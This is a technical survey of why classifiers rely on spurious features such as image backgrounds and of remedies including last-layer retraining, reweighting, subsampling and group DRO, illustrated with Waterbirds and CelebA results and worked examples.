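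The word "easy" can also make the argument circular. Qiu and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by how long gradient training takes to learn it, so the claim that networks learn easy features first is close to true by definition. Other definitions avoid this problem. Shah and colleagues count the pieces of a decision boundary. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) defines an easy feature as one with little noise relative to its strength, and proves that, in two-layer networks, a feature with much less relative noise than the others determines almost the entire output early in training. Even so, the measurement on Waterbirds shows whether backgrounds or birds are easier only for that dataset, and for new photographs one would usually have to train a network to find out.

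A network that learns the easy feature first can still learn the core rule later. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, raising the share of examples on which the two rules agreed had little effect on the time needed to learn the core rule until the share passed a threshold, after which that time rose steeply. Even at 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the core rule perfectly, but it had an unlimited supply of new examples. With limited data, the slower learning led to worse final accuracy.

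## What a fully trained network has memorised, and which features it leaves unused

A network that trains many times on the same images can get the rare ones right by memorising them, without learning the core feature. Memorising an image means fitting it through details that no other image shares, such as a particular arrangement of leaves. This lowers the training loss but doesn't help with new images, so a network can classify all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly and still get more than a quarter of new ones wrong. The network could instead have learned to recognise the birds and memorised only a few odd-looking ones. Researchers have tried to explain why it uses the background and memorises the exceptions, and to find out whether it has learned anything about birds that a later correction could use.

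### Model size and the rare groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained models of many sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds. A model is overparameterised once it has more than enough parameters to classify every training example correctly. For CelebA they widened the layers of a small image network. For Waterbirds they passed the images through a fixed pretrained network and trained a linear classifier on up to 10,000 random combinations of its outputs. In the main experiments they weighted the loss so that every group counted equally.

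| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Overparameterised | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random combinations | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Overparameterised | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The larger models had lower average test error but higher worst-group error. They did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, although they had fitted every training example in them. Without the equal weighting, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every size, so the larger models lost the benefit of the weighting, but their size did not create the problem. This also qualifies Bachoc and colleagues' advice to use larger networks, since a larger network may fit the rare training examples sooner only because it memorises them.

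In simulated data, Sagawa and colleagues drew 90% of the examples from the common groups and made the core inputs much noisier than the spurious ones. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers removed the spurious signal or made the groups equal in size, large models did better than small ones on the worst group.

### Why memorising the exceptions can take less norm

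An overparameterised model can reach zero training error in many ways, and the training method determines which one it reaches. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, gradient descent slowly approaches the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. Up to scale, this is the classifier with the smallest norm that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

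$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for every } i$$

Sagawa and colleagues analysed inputs made up of one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. With enough noise features, the noise in one example is almost unrelated to the noise in any other, so weights that match one example's noise change the output for that example and hardly affect the rest. The model can memorise any example in this way, but each one it memorises adds to the squared norm, which is the sum of the squared weights.

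A small example illustrates the comparison. It has 100 photographs, 95 common and 5 rare. The background input is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in the common photographs but not in the rare ones. The bird input agrees with the label in 80% of each group. In the other 20%, the bird is blurred or half hidden, and the input has the wrong sign. Each photograph also has a private input, which equals the label in that photograph and is zero in all the others.

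If the background has a weight of 1, the common photographs have a margin of 1 and the rare ones a margin of −1. Each rare photograph then needs a private weight of 2 to reach a margin of 1, which adds 4 to the squared norm.

| Rule | Weight on the rule, squared | Photographs to memorise | Cost of memorising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 1 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| Bird only | 1 | 20 | 80 | 81 |

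The background rule has a smaller sum of squared weights than the bird rule because it has fewer exceptions to memorise. A model can also combine the two rules and memorise a little of every photograph. The combination with the smallest sum, 17.8, puts a weight of 0.80 on the background and 0.16 on the bird, and it classifies all 100 training photographs correctly. On new photographs, the memorised weights contribute nothing. The model gets every common photograph right and every rare one wrong, even when the bird is clear, because 0.16 − 0.80 is negative. If 50 of the 100 training photographs were rare, the sum for the background rule would be 201, and the bird rule would have the smaller sum.

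Sagawa and colleagues prove the general version:

$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\text{rare}}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, σ² is the size of the noise, and the γs are constants. The weight norm needed to fit the training data with the spurious feature grows with the number of rare examples, while the norm needed with the core feature grows with the total number of examples. The resulting theorem covers an extreme case, in which at most one example in 2,001 is rare and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core one. A sufficiently overparameterised model then gets at least two thirds of some group wrong, while a model without noise inputs, trained with equal group weights, can keep its error below one quarter in every group.

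The minimisation also shows how extra weight on rare examples can fail. Counting a rare photograph ten times only repeats a constraint the solution already meets, so a linear model that fits every training example and trains for long enough reaches the same classifier with or without the extra weight. Discarding common photographs changes the solution because it removes constraints. Extra weight can still help if something stops the model from fitting every example. In the experiments, a strong penalty on large parameters reduced the worst-group error of large models trained with the groups weighted equally, but it did not help models trained in the standard way.

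The background model is better if only average accuracy matters. In the example, it gets 95% of new photographs right when they come from the same source as the training set, compared with 80% for the bird rule. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss as long as the correlation holds.

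### When the core feature is never wrong

The argument so far works only if the core feature is often misleading. If the bird input in the example were always right, the optimal solution would put a weight of 0.95 on the bird and only 0.04 on the background. In Waterbirds the bird does determine the label, so another step is needed to apply the argument there.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from the same puzzle. When one core input always equals the label and one spurious input usually does, the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious input, however strong the correlation. Real images differ from this setup because objects of the same class vary. When the researchers classified handwritten digits by shape alone, the norm the classifier needed grew with the number of training images. They don't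 prove why, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the difficult cases.

This growth produces what they call a geometric skew. Let *w*<sub>all</sub> be the smallest weights that classify all the training examples by core features, and *w*<sub>rare</sub> the smallest that classify just the rare ones. Because the rare group is small, *w*<sub>rare</sub> has a smaller norm. A classifier can therefore save norm by using the spurious feature for the common examples and adding core weights that are only large enough for the rare ones. If ρ is the ratio of the norm of *w*<sub>rare</sub> to that of *w*<sub>all</sub>, and the spurious input is +1 or −1, its weight satisfies

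$$1 - 2\sqrt{\rho} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

At ρ = 0.04 the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Switching the background then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. Above ρ = 0.25 the lower bound is not positive, so for moderately small rare groups the theorem doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the background. At ρ = 1 the upper bound is zero, so the classifier ignores the background.

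Geometric skew is separate from the advantage that common examples get during gradient training. To isolate that advantage, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which each image appeared once with a matching spurious cue and once with a contradictory one, then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating images doesn't change the max-margin classifier, but networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the cue. A network can therefore acquire the bias even when using the cue doesn't reduce the norm needed to fit the data.

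*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that favouring large margins can make a model fail on rare groups even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the model has fewer parameters than training examples. The paper's linear model had 300 inputs and 1,000 training examples. One input was the label itself, another was a spurious attribute that matched the label in 90% of examples and was scaled up by a factor of 10, and the other 298 were random noise. After long training, the model classified every training example correctly, but on new data it was right on about 90% of the common group and 30% of the rare group.

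The factor of 10 matters because a spurious weight of only 0.1 gives the common examples a margin of 1, whereas the core input would need a weight of 1. The model then fits the rare examples through noise. Suppose its noise weights are a small multiple of the sum of the noise vectors of the 100 or so rare training examples, each multiplied by its label. Before scaling, this sum adds about 298 to each rare example's margin and shifts any other example's margin by a random amount of around 173. The rare margins therefore rise while most of the common ones stay positive. Puli and colleagues prove that, for a small enough rare group and a strong enough spurious input, the max-margin classifier depends more on the spurious input than on the core one. Such a classifier does no better than chance on new rare examples.

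They also prove that, in this setting, a classifier with exactly equal margins on all examples uses only the core feature. A spurious feature makes margins unequal because it helps one group and harms the other. This led them to loss functions that discourage large margins, for example

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right) + \lambda\, f(x)^2$$

which is the penalty on large outputs that the gradient-starvation researchers had proposed for another reason. With settings chosen on group-labelled validation data, it raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA and from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments. Each figure averages only two runs. *Just Train Twice* reached 71.7% on Waterbirds in the same comparison, far below the 86.7% that Liu and colleagues had published, so the comparison may understate how well two-stage methods can do.

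The same account may explain why Idrissi and colleagues gained so much from tuning alone. Puli and colleagues found that results on CelebA differed by more than 20 points between settings of standard training. Their best run used a large learning rate and a strong penalty on weights, and had a loss of about 0.4 on both groups. They argue that unstable training kept the margins from growing.

A weakness of all these arguments is that max-margin results describe where a model ends up after very long training. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) retrained the final linear layer of networks on held-out examples and compared it with the max-margin classifier for the same data. After ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained layer had still not converged to that classifier. The norm argument gives the direction in which long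 training pushes a model, but in practice networks may stop well short of the max-margin solution.

### Memorisation as a guide to choosing data

If rare examples are the ones a model has to memorise, a measure of memorisation might find them. A standard measure is how much less likely a model is to classify an example correctly when that example is left out of training. Computing this requires many training runs, so Fazla and Hashemi use the example's total loss over all epochs instead.

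They add that a single score mixes the difficulty of a background that contradicts the label with the difficulty of an unusual bird. The background dominates the score, so an ordinary bird on the wrong background can score higher than an unusual bird on the right one. Similarly, in the smallest-weight solution to the worked example, a common photograph with a misleading bird needs a private weight of 0.36, whereas a rare photograph with a clear bird needs 1.64.

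To separate the two, they train a first model that gives more weight to the examples with the lowest loss after each epoch, which deliberately amplifies its bias. They then freeze it and train a second model on the loss

$$\ell\big(y,\; f_{\text{core}}(x) + \log f_{\text{spurious}}(x)\big)$$

where *f*<sub>spurious</sub> is the first model's output probabilities. The frozen model already accounts for what the background predicts, so the second model gains most by learning the rest. Each image ends up with one total loss for its background and another for its bird. Standard training on a tenth of the Waterbirds images, chosen with these two scores, improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

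The background dominates an ordinary score, which helps when looking for rare groups but is a fault when choosing a small training set that should also cover difficult birds.

### Last-layer retraining

A network that classifies bird photos by their background may still contain information about the bird. Most image classifiers have many layers that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer that weighs those features to give an answer. The failure could be in either part.

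Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by removing the background. A pretrained ResNet-50 with standard training on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. On the same test birds against plain grey, it scored 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. Even a network trained without any rare images scored 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the original pictures. The output for a whole picture was also roughly the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, so a strong background signal can outweigh a good bird signal.

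The researchers also reversed the task, training networks to name the background with the bird as the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, and it rose to 93.1% when they removed the birds. The bird can therefore cause a pretrained network to misclassify the background, much as the background can cause it to misclassify the bird, so the difference in learning speed probably does not fully explain Waterbirds.

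Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, corrects only the final layer:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and keep everything else fixed.
3. Take held-out examples with group labels, and draw a random subset with equally many from each group. On Waterbirds this gives about 500 images.
4. Compute the features of each image, 2,048 numbers for a ResNet-50, and put them on a common scale.
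5. Fit a new linear classifier to these features by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
6. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The table compares the result with group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the worst group's loss and needs a group label for every training example.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard | Worst group, last layer retrained | Worst group, group DRO | Average, standard | Average, last layer retrained |
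|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining one layer thus roughly matches group DRO, with some loss of average accuracy. The penalty in step 5 matters because there are four times as many features as images. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7%.

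In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether methods such as group DRO learn better features or only a better final layer. On Waterbirds, standard training reached 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%. After the researchers retrained the last layer of both networks, the figures were 91.1% and 90%. On every dataset they tried, features from the specialised methods were at most one or two points better than those from standard training.

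Similarly, on CelebA, networks trained without the penalty on large weights had the lowest worst-group accuracy before last-layer retraining and the highest after it. Much of the benefit of careful tuning may therefore also come from the last layer.

### Why retraining seemed to work on imbalanced data

Deep feature reweighting needs group-balanced data, but in 2023 LaBonte and co-authors reported that last-layer retraining improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out examples were as imbalanced as the training set. They called this a "free lunch". Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte, tried to explain the result and largely withdrew that description.

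The first hypothesis involved neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the features of all training examples in a class converge towards the class mean. Common examples dominate that mean, so the final layer would become biased towards them. Held-out examples don't collapse, because the network has never trained on them. Retraining that layer on them might then approach a max-margin classifier that treats the groups more fairly.

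To test this they measured the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between classes:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\right)$$

*K* is the number of classes, the Σs are covariance matrices, and † marks a pseudo-inverse, used here in place of division. The measure goes to zero under full collapse. On all four benchmarks it fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out examples were within a factor of ten of each other. The part of the hypothesis about margins was no better supported, given how slowly retraining approaches the max-margin classifier. A group's smallest margin on held-out data was also only weakly correlated with its test accuracy, with coefficients between −0.14 and 0.53.

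They support the explanation that the held-out data had been better balanced after all. They varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of that of the common ones, separately for the first training stage and the held-out set, while keeping the total amount of data in each stage fixed. For a fair comparison, they added the held-out examples to the training data of the networks that were not retrained. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it lowered accuracy when the held-out set was less balanced.

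The worst-group accuracy of a retrained network also tracked that of an ordinary network trained at the same group ratio, with correlations above 0.99 on CivilComments and about 0.9 or higher on Waterbirds. The correlations were less consistent on CelebA, where one was only 0.35. The evidence, from three runs per setting, is good that group balance is the main cause, but it may not be the only one.

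This also explains the earlier result. On Waterbirds, the held-out images in the 2023 experiments came from the validation set, which has balanced backgrounds like the test set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks had been trained with a form of class balancing that lowers worst-group accuracy, so retraining had more room to improve it. Without any class balancing, retraining on equally imbalanced data gave no clear improvement on any of the four datasets.

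Some methods create the balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting retrains the last layer, weighting each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γ*p*), where *p* is the original network's probability for the correct label, with a further correction for class size. At γ = 4, an example with *p* = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with *p* = 0.9. The network does badly on rare groups, so their examples tend to get more weight, which makes the held-out set effectively more balanced.

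### Outweighed features and missing features

Last-layer retraining succeeds if a network's features contain the necessary information, even if the network didn't learn it from the dataset in question. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks only to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then retrained the last layer to classify a second image placed below the digit. Accuracy was about 92% for sevens versus nines and for coats versus dresses, but 61.4% for cars versus trucks. General-purpose features are enough for simple shapes, so recovering a core feature from a network doesn't prove that training taught it.

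Pretraining raises the same problem on a larger scale. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured the worst-group accuracies below, all after retraining the last layer on balanced data. ImageNet is the large, general photo collection used for pretraining.

| How the network got its features | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
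| The dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On CelebA, a network can learn most of what it needs from the dataset's 162,770 photographs. Starting from random parameters, it learns hair colour well enough for a new last layer to use it, but other features outweigh hair colour before retraining, when worst-group accuracy is only 39.8%. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer of a network without pretraining raises worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%, barely above guessing, because the network never properly learned to recognise birds from 4,795 images. A pretrained network does not have to learn birds from those images alone. Izmailov and colleagues note that a larger version of ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. A network pretrained on that version scored 94% when its features were not trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% when they were.

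How well a network learns a core feature also depends on the strength of the spurious correlation. Shah and colleagues had shown that networks ignore a photograph of a vehicle if a digit beside it always matches the label. Kirichenko and colleagues found in a similar test that the vehicle was hard to recover from the network's features when the correlation was perfect. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training examples, a new last layer recovered the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. A few exceptions can therefore be enough for a network to learn a core feature that it then underuses.

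These differences affect any remedy that only changes the weights of training examples. If the core feature is present but outweighed, reweighting only has to shift the balance in the final layer, which a few hundred examples can do. Memorisation still interferes if the network has already fitted those examples. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on a balanced part of the training set that included blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 80.7% when the first stage of training had also included these men, and 89.0% when they had been held out of it, so that the features had not yet adapted to their photographs. The same change raised worst-group accuracy from 58.0% to 66.5% on CivilComments but made almost no difference on Waterbirds.

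If the core feature is missing, new weights alone are unlikely to supply it. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network from random parameters on balanced Waterbirds validation images, where no group was rare and the background did not predict the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.6%. Nearly all methods with high reported accuracy on Waterbirds start from ImageNet features, so Izmailov and colleagues advise against using the dataset as the main test of whether a method learns better features.

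## Reweighting, resampling and worst-group training when the groups are known

Refitting the final layer on a few hundred group-balanced examples can correct much of the failure on rare groups, so the network has often already learned the core feature. This doesn't establish the second premise of the argument for amplifying bias, which concerns training, when a network can memorise rare examples instead of learning from them. The most favourable test of that premise is to give rare groups extra weight when every training example has a correct group label. If this fails, there is no point in guessing the groups. Otherwise, the results are a benchmark for methods that have to guess.

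### Three ways to balance the groups

Upweighting, which statisticians call importance weighting, multiplies each example's loss by a number that depends on its group. In a training set of *n* examples and *K* groups, all groups have equal influence if the weight is

$$w_g = \frac{n}{K\, n_g}$$

Oversampling leaves the loss alone but draws rare examples more often, so that each mini-batch (the handful of examples used for one training step) contains on average equally many from every group. Subsampling discards examples at random before training starts, until every group is as small as the smallest. For Waterbirds, this gives:

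| Group | Training images | Weight | Kept by subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 56 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.5 | 56 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.4 | 56 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 56 |

Under reweighting, an image of a waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as one of a landbird on land. Under oversampling, each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land appears about 21 times in every 4,795 draws. Subsampling keeps only 224 images, less than 5% of the data.

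The formula can also be applied to classes instead of groups, which requires no group labels. Landbirds then get a weight of 0.65 and waterbirds 2.15. Each rare group has 2.5% of the total weight and each common group has 47.5%, so the spurious correlation is as strong as before.

### Group DRO

Fixed weights treat a small group as a hard one, which it may not be. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead adjusts the weights during training according to each group's loss. Other researchers had proposed it for different kinds of shift in the data, and Sagawa and colleagues gave it a more stable training algorithm and tested it on large neural networks. The objective is

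$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_g q_g = 1$$

The two forms are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Switching all the weight to the worst group at every step makes training unstable, so the algorithm moves it gradually and alternates between two updates:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta_q L_h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g$$

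The two-weight model used to explain gradient training illustrates both updates. After three steps of standard training, its core weight was 0.58 and its spurious weight was 0.99, with a loss of 0.25 on common examples and 1.10 on rare ones. Suppose we switch to group DRO at that point, starting with equal group weights and setting both step sizes to 1.

In the first iteration, the common group's weight becomes 0.5 × *e*<sup>0.25</sup> = 0.64 and the rare group's becomes 0.5 × *e*<sup>1.10</sup> = 1.51. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.30 and 0.70. The slope of the loss is 0.22 for each common example and 0.67 for each rare one, so the spurious weight changes by 0.30 × 0.22 − 0.70 × 0.67 = −0.40. The core weight rises by (0.30 × 0.22 + 0.70 × 0.67) / 2 = 0.27.

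In the second iteration, the losses are 0.31 and 0.78. The group weights become 0.30 × *e*<sup>0.31</sup> = 0.41 and 0.70 × *e*<sup>0.78</sup> = 1.53, or 0.21 and 0.79 after dividing by their sum. The pulls are now 0.27 and 0.54, so the spurious weight falls by another 0.37 and the core weight rises by 0.24.

| | *q* common | *q* rare | *w<sub>c</sub>* | *w<sub>s</sub>* | Common loss | Rare loss |
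|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Iteration 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Iteration 2 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.09 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The rare margin is now 0.5 × 1.09 − 0.22 = 0.33, so the model classifies the rare examples correctly. Standard training took nearly 90 steps to do this. Fixed equal weights would take three steps from the same starting point, so most of the improvement in this example comes from balancing the groups and only a little from adapting the weights.

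On MultiNLI, group DRO, which adapts the group weights during training, reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 64.8% for equal fixed group weights. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the fixed weights overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. For convex losses, which have a single valley, some set of fixed weights always leads to the group DRO solution, but this is not guaranteed for neural networks. In a constructed example with one parameter and two data points, a compromise value keeps both losses at or below 0.6, but minimising any weighted average of the losses leads to a different value, where one of the losses is 1.0.

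Group DRO also helps when the groups are imperfect. One CelebA experiment replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick, added four irrelevant attributes such as glasses and smiling, and trained on the resulting 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with standard training.

### Why group DRO needs regularisation

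These results depend on regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried a much stronger penalty on large parameters (10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA). Separately, they tried stopping training early, after one epoch for photographs and three for MultiNLI.

| Regularisation | Dataset | Worst group in training: standard / group DRO | Worst group in test: standard / group DRO |
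|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Waterbirds | 100% / 100% | 60.0% / 76.9% |
| Usual | CelebA | 99.9% / 100% | 41.1% / 41.1% |
| Usual | MultiNLI | 99.9% / 99.0% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% / 97.5% | 21.3% / 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4% / 93.4% | 37.8% / 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% / 74.2% | 6.7% / 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% / 85.1% | 25.0% / 88.3% |
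| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% / 83.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With the usual settings, both kinds of network fit nearly every training example. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so group DRO has no worst group left to improve. When a network can't fit every example, standard training makes its errors on the rare groups, so regularisation alone lowered its worst-group accuracy on the photographs. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly. A stronger penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

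Sagawa and colleagues say that the two methods perform similarly under the usual settings. That is true on CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds, group DRO was 17 points better even though it had fitted every training image.

Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To allow for this, the researchers added *C*/√*n<sub>g</sub>* to each group's loss before choosing the worst group. At *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training continues to favour the small group after the training losses are equal. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

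### How weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018) had already found, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, that class weights can lose their effect as training continues. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 photographs of each, and weighted the classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that number had no clear relationship to the weights.

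The networks also came to agree on individual images. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same answer, compared with 78% of networks that were weighted identically but had different random starting points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 82% comes from majority votes over nine networks, which removes some randomness. The effect of the weights can take much longer to fade than training normally lasts. With the more extreme weights, a language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing needed more than 100 epochs before its share of "same" answers settled. Engineers typically train that model on a new task for three or four epochs. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of these experiments and came to the same conclusion.

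For linear models that can fit every training example, the explanation is that long training leads to the same max-margin classifier with or without extra weight. The logistic loss shows how a weight fades along the way. For a large margin *m*, the weighted loss is approximately

$$w \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right) \approx w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

A weight of 62 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by log 62, or about 4.1. Gradient descent keeps scaling up the parameters, so the margins grow without limit while this reduction stays fixed.

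The fading can be very slow. If two examples have no features in common and training takes small steps, each example's margin grows roughly as log(*wt*), where *w* is its weight and *t* is the number of steps times the learning rate. With weights of 1 and 62 and a learning rate of 0.01, the heavier example's margin is 1.9 times the other's after 10,000 steps and still 1.3 times after 100 million. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) also finds that weights affect how fast linear models converge on data they can fit perfectly.

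Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training, as they do in group DRO. Their proof is simplest for a linear model with squared loss, where each step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\, x_i \left(f^{(t)}(x_i) - y_i\right)$$

The step is a combination of the training inputs *x<sub>i</sub>*, whatever the weights *q<sub>i</sub>*. If no input is a combination of the others, only one sum of such steps leads to a model that fits all *n* examples exactly. The weights therefore affect only the path to that model. To check this, the researchers trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Standard training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

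They prove a similar result for very wide networks with squared loss. If training with a penalty on the parameters still brings the final training loss below ε, the outputs on new inputs differ from those of standard training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. Regularisation therefore has to be strong enough to worsen the fit on the training data before reweighting can make much difference, which matches the group DRO experiments.

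### When the weights keep their effect

The argument requires a model that fits every training example and trains for a very long time. A model that is too small, heavily penalised or stopped early doesn't meet these conditions. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They attribute the difference to dropout allowing the parameters to grow without limit.

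Some of the effect also remained after 1,000 epochs in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. This remaining effect disappeared when the researchers removed batch normalisation, and they could not explain why. The ResNet-50 in the group DRO experiments uses batch normalisation, which may partly explain its 17-point gain on Waterbirds, although the same network gained nothing on CelebA.

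Discarding examples still changes the solution. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cats or dogs from the training set, the predictions shifted towards the larger class, and weights did not correct the shift.

The shape of the loss also matters. Zhai and colleagues describe a loss that falls like 1/*m*<sup>α</sup> at large margins instead of exponentially. With that loss, the ratio between the margins of the two unrelated examples settles at *w*<sup>1/(α+2)</sup>. For α = 1 and a weight of 62, the rare example keeps a margin about four times as large however long training lasts. Other losses directly require larger margins on small groups. For these, multiplying the model's output by a group-dependent factor changes the final solution, whereas adding a constant changes only the path training takes to it.

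The theory for wide networks also assumes that training barely changes their features, and it doesn't cover logistic loss without regularisation, because the parameters then grow too large for the approximation to hold. It explains why reweighting can fail, but it can't predict how much reweighting will help a particular pretrained network after a few epochs.

### Discarding data compared with reweighting it

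If the effect of reweighting fades but the effect of discarding examples does not, subsampling should depend less on regularisation than reweighting does. Idrissi and colleagues provide a direct test. The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy at the best of 50 settings, chosen on validation data with group labels. For the last column, the choice is limited to settings with a weak penalty and no early stopping.

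| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Mean, weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Oversampling by class | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 69.7% |
| Subsampling by class | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 61.1% |
| Oversampling by group | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 66.4% |
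| Subsampling by group | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 70.2% |

With weak regularisation, the advantage of group oversampling over standard training shrinks from 4.9 points to 2.3. The advantage of group subsampling grows from 5.3 points to 13.2, because its accuracy hardly changes while that of standard training falls. Group subsampling is also faster, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues therefore recommend trying it first.

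Stopping early makes oversampling behave somewhat like subsampling. Their best oversampled Waterbirds network trained for three epochs, which used each waterbird on land about 64 times on average but left about 36% of the landbirds on land unused.

Sampling noise can account for differences of a few points between methods. CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men, so at 85% accuracy the choice of test images alone gives a standard error of about 2.7 points. The gap between group DRO and the simple methods on MultiNLI is too large to be sampling noise. Negation words occur in 7% of the training pairs, but balancing the groups raises their share to half. Idrissi and colleagues argue that this overcorrects for a mild correlation, since subsampling discards most of the data and oversampling with early stopping has a similar effect. Group DRO can make a smaller change to the weights.

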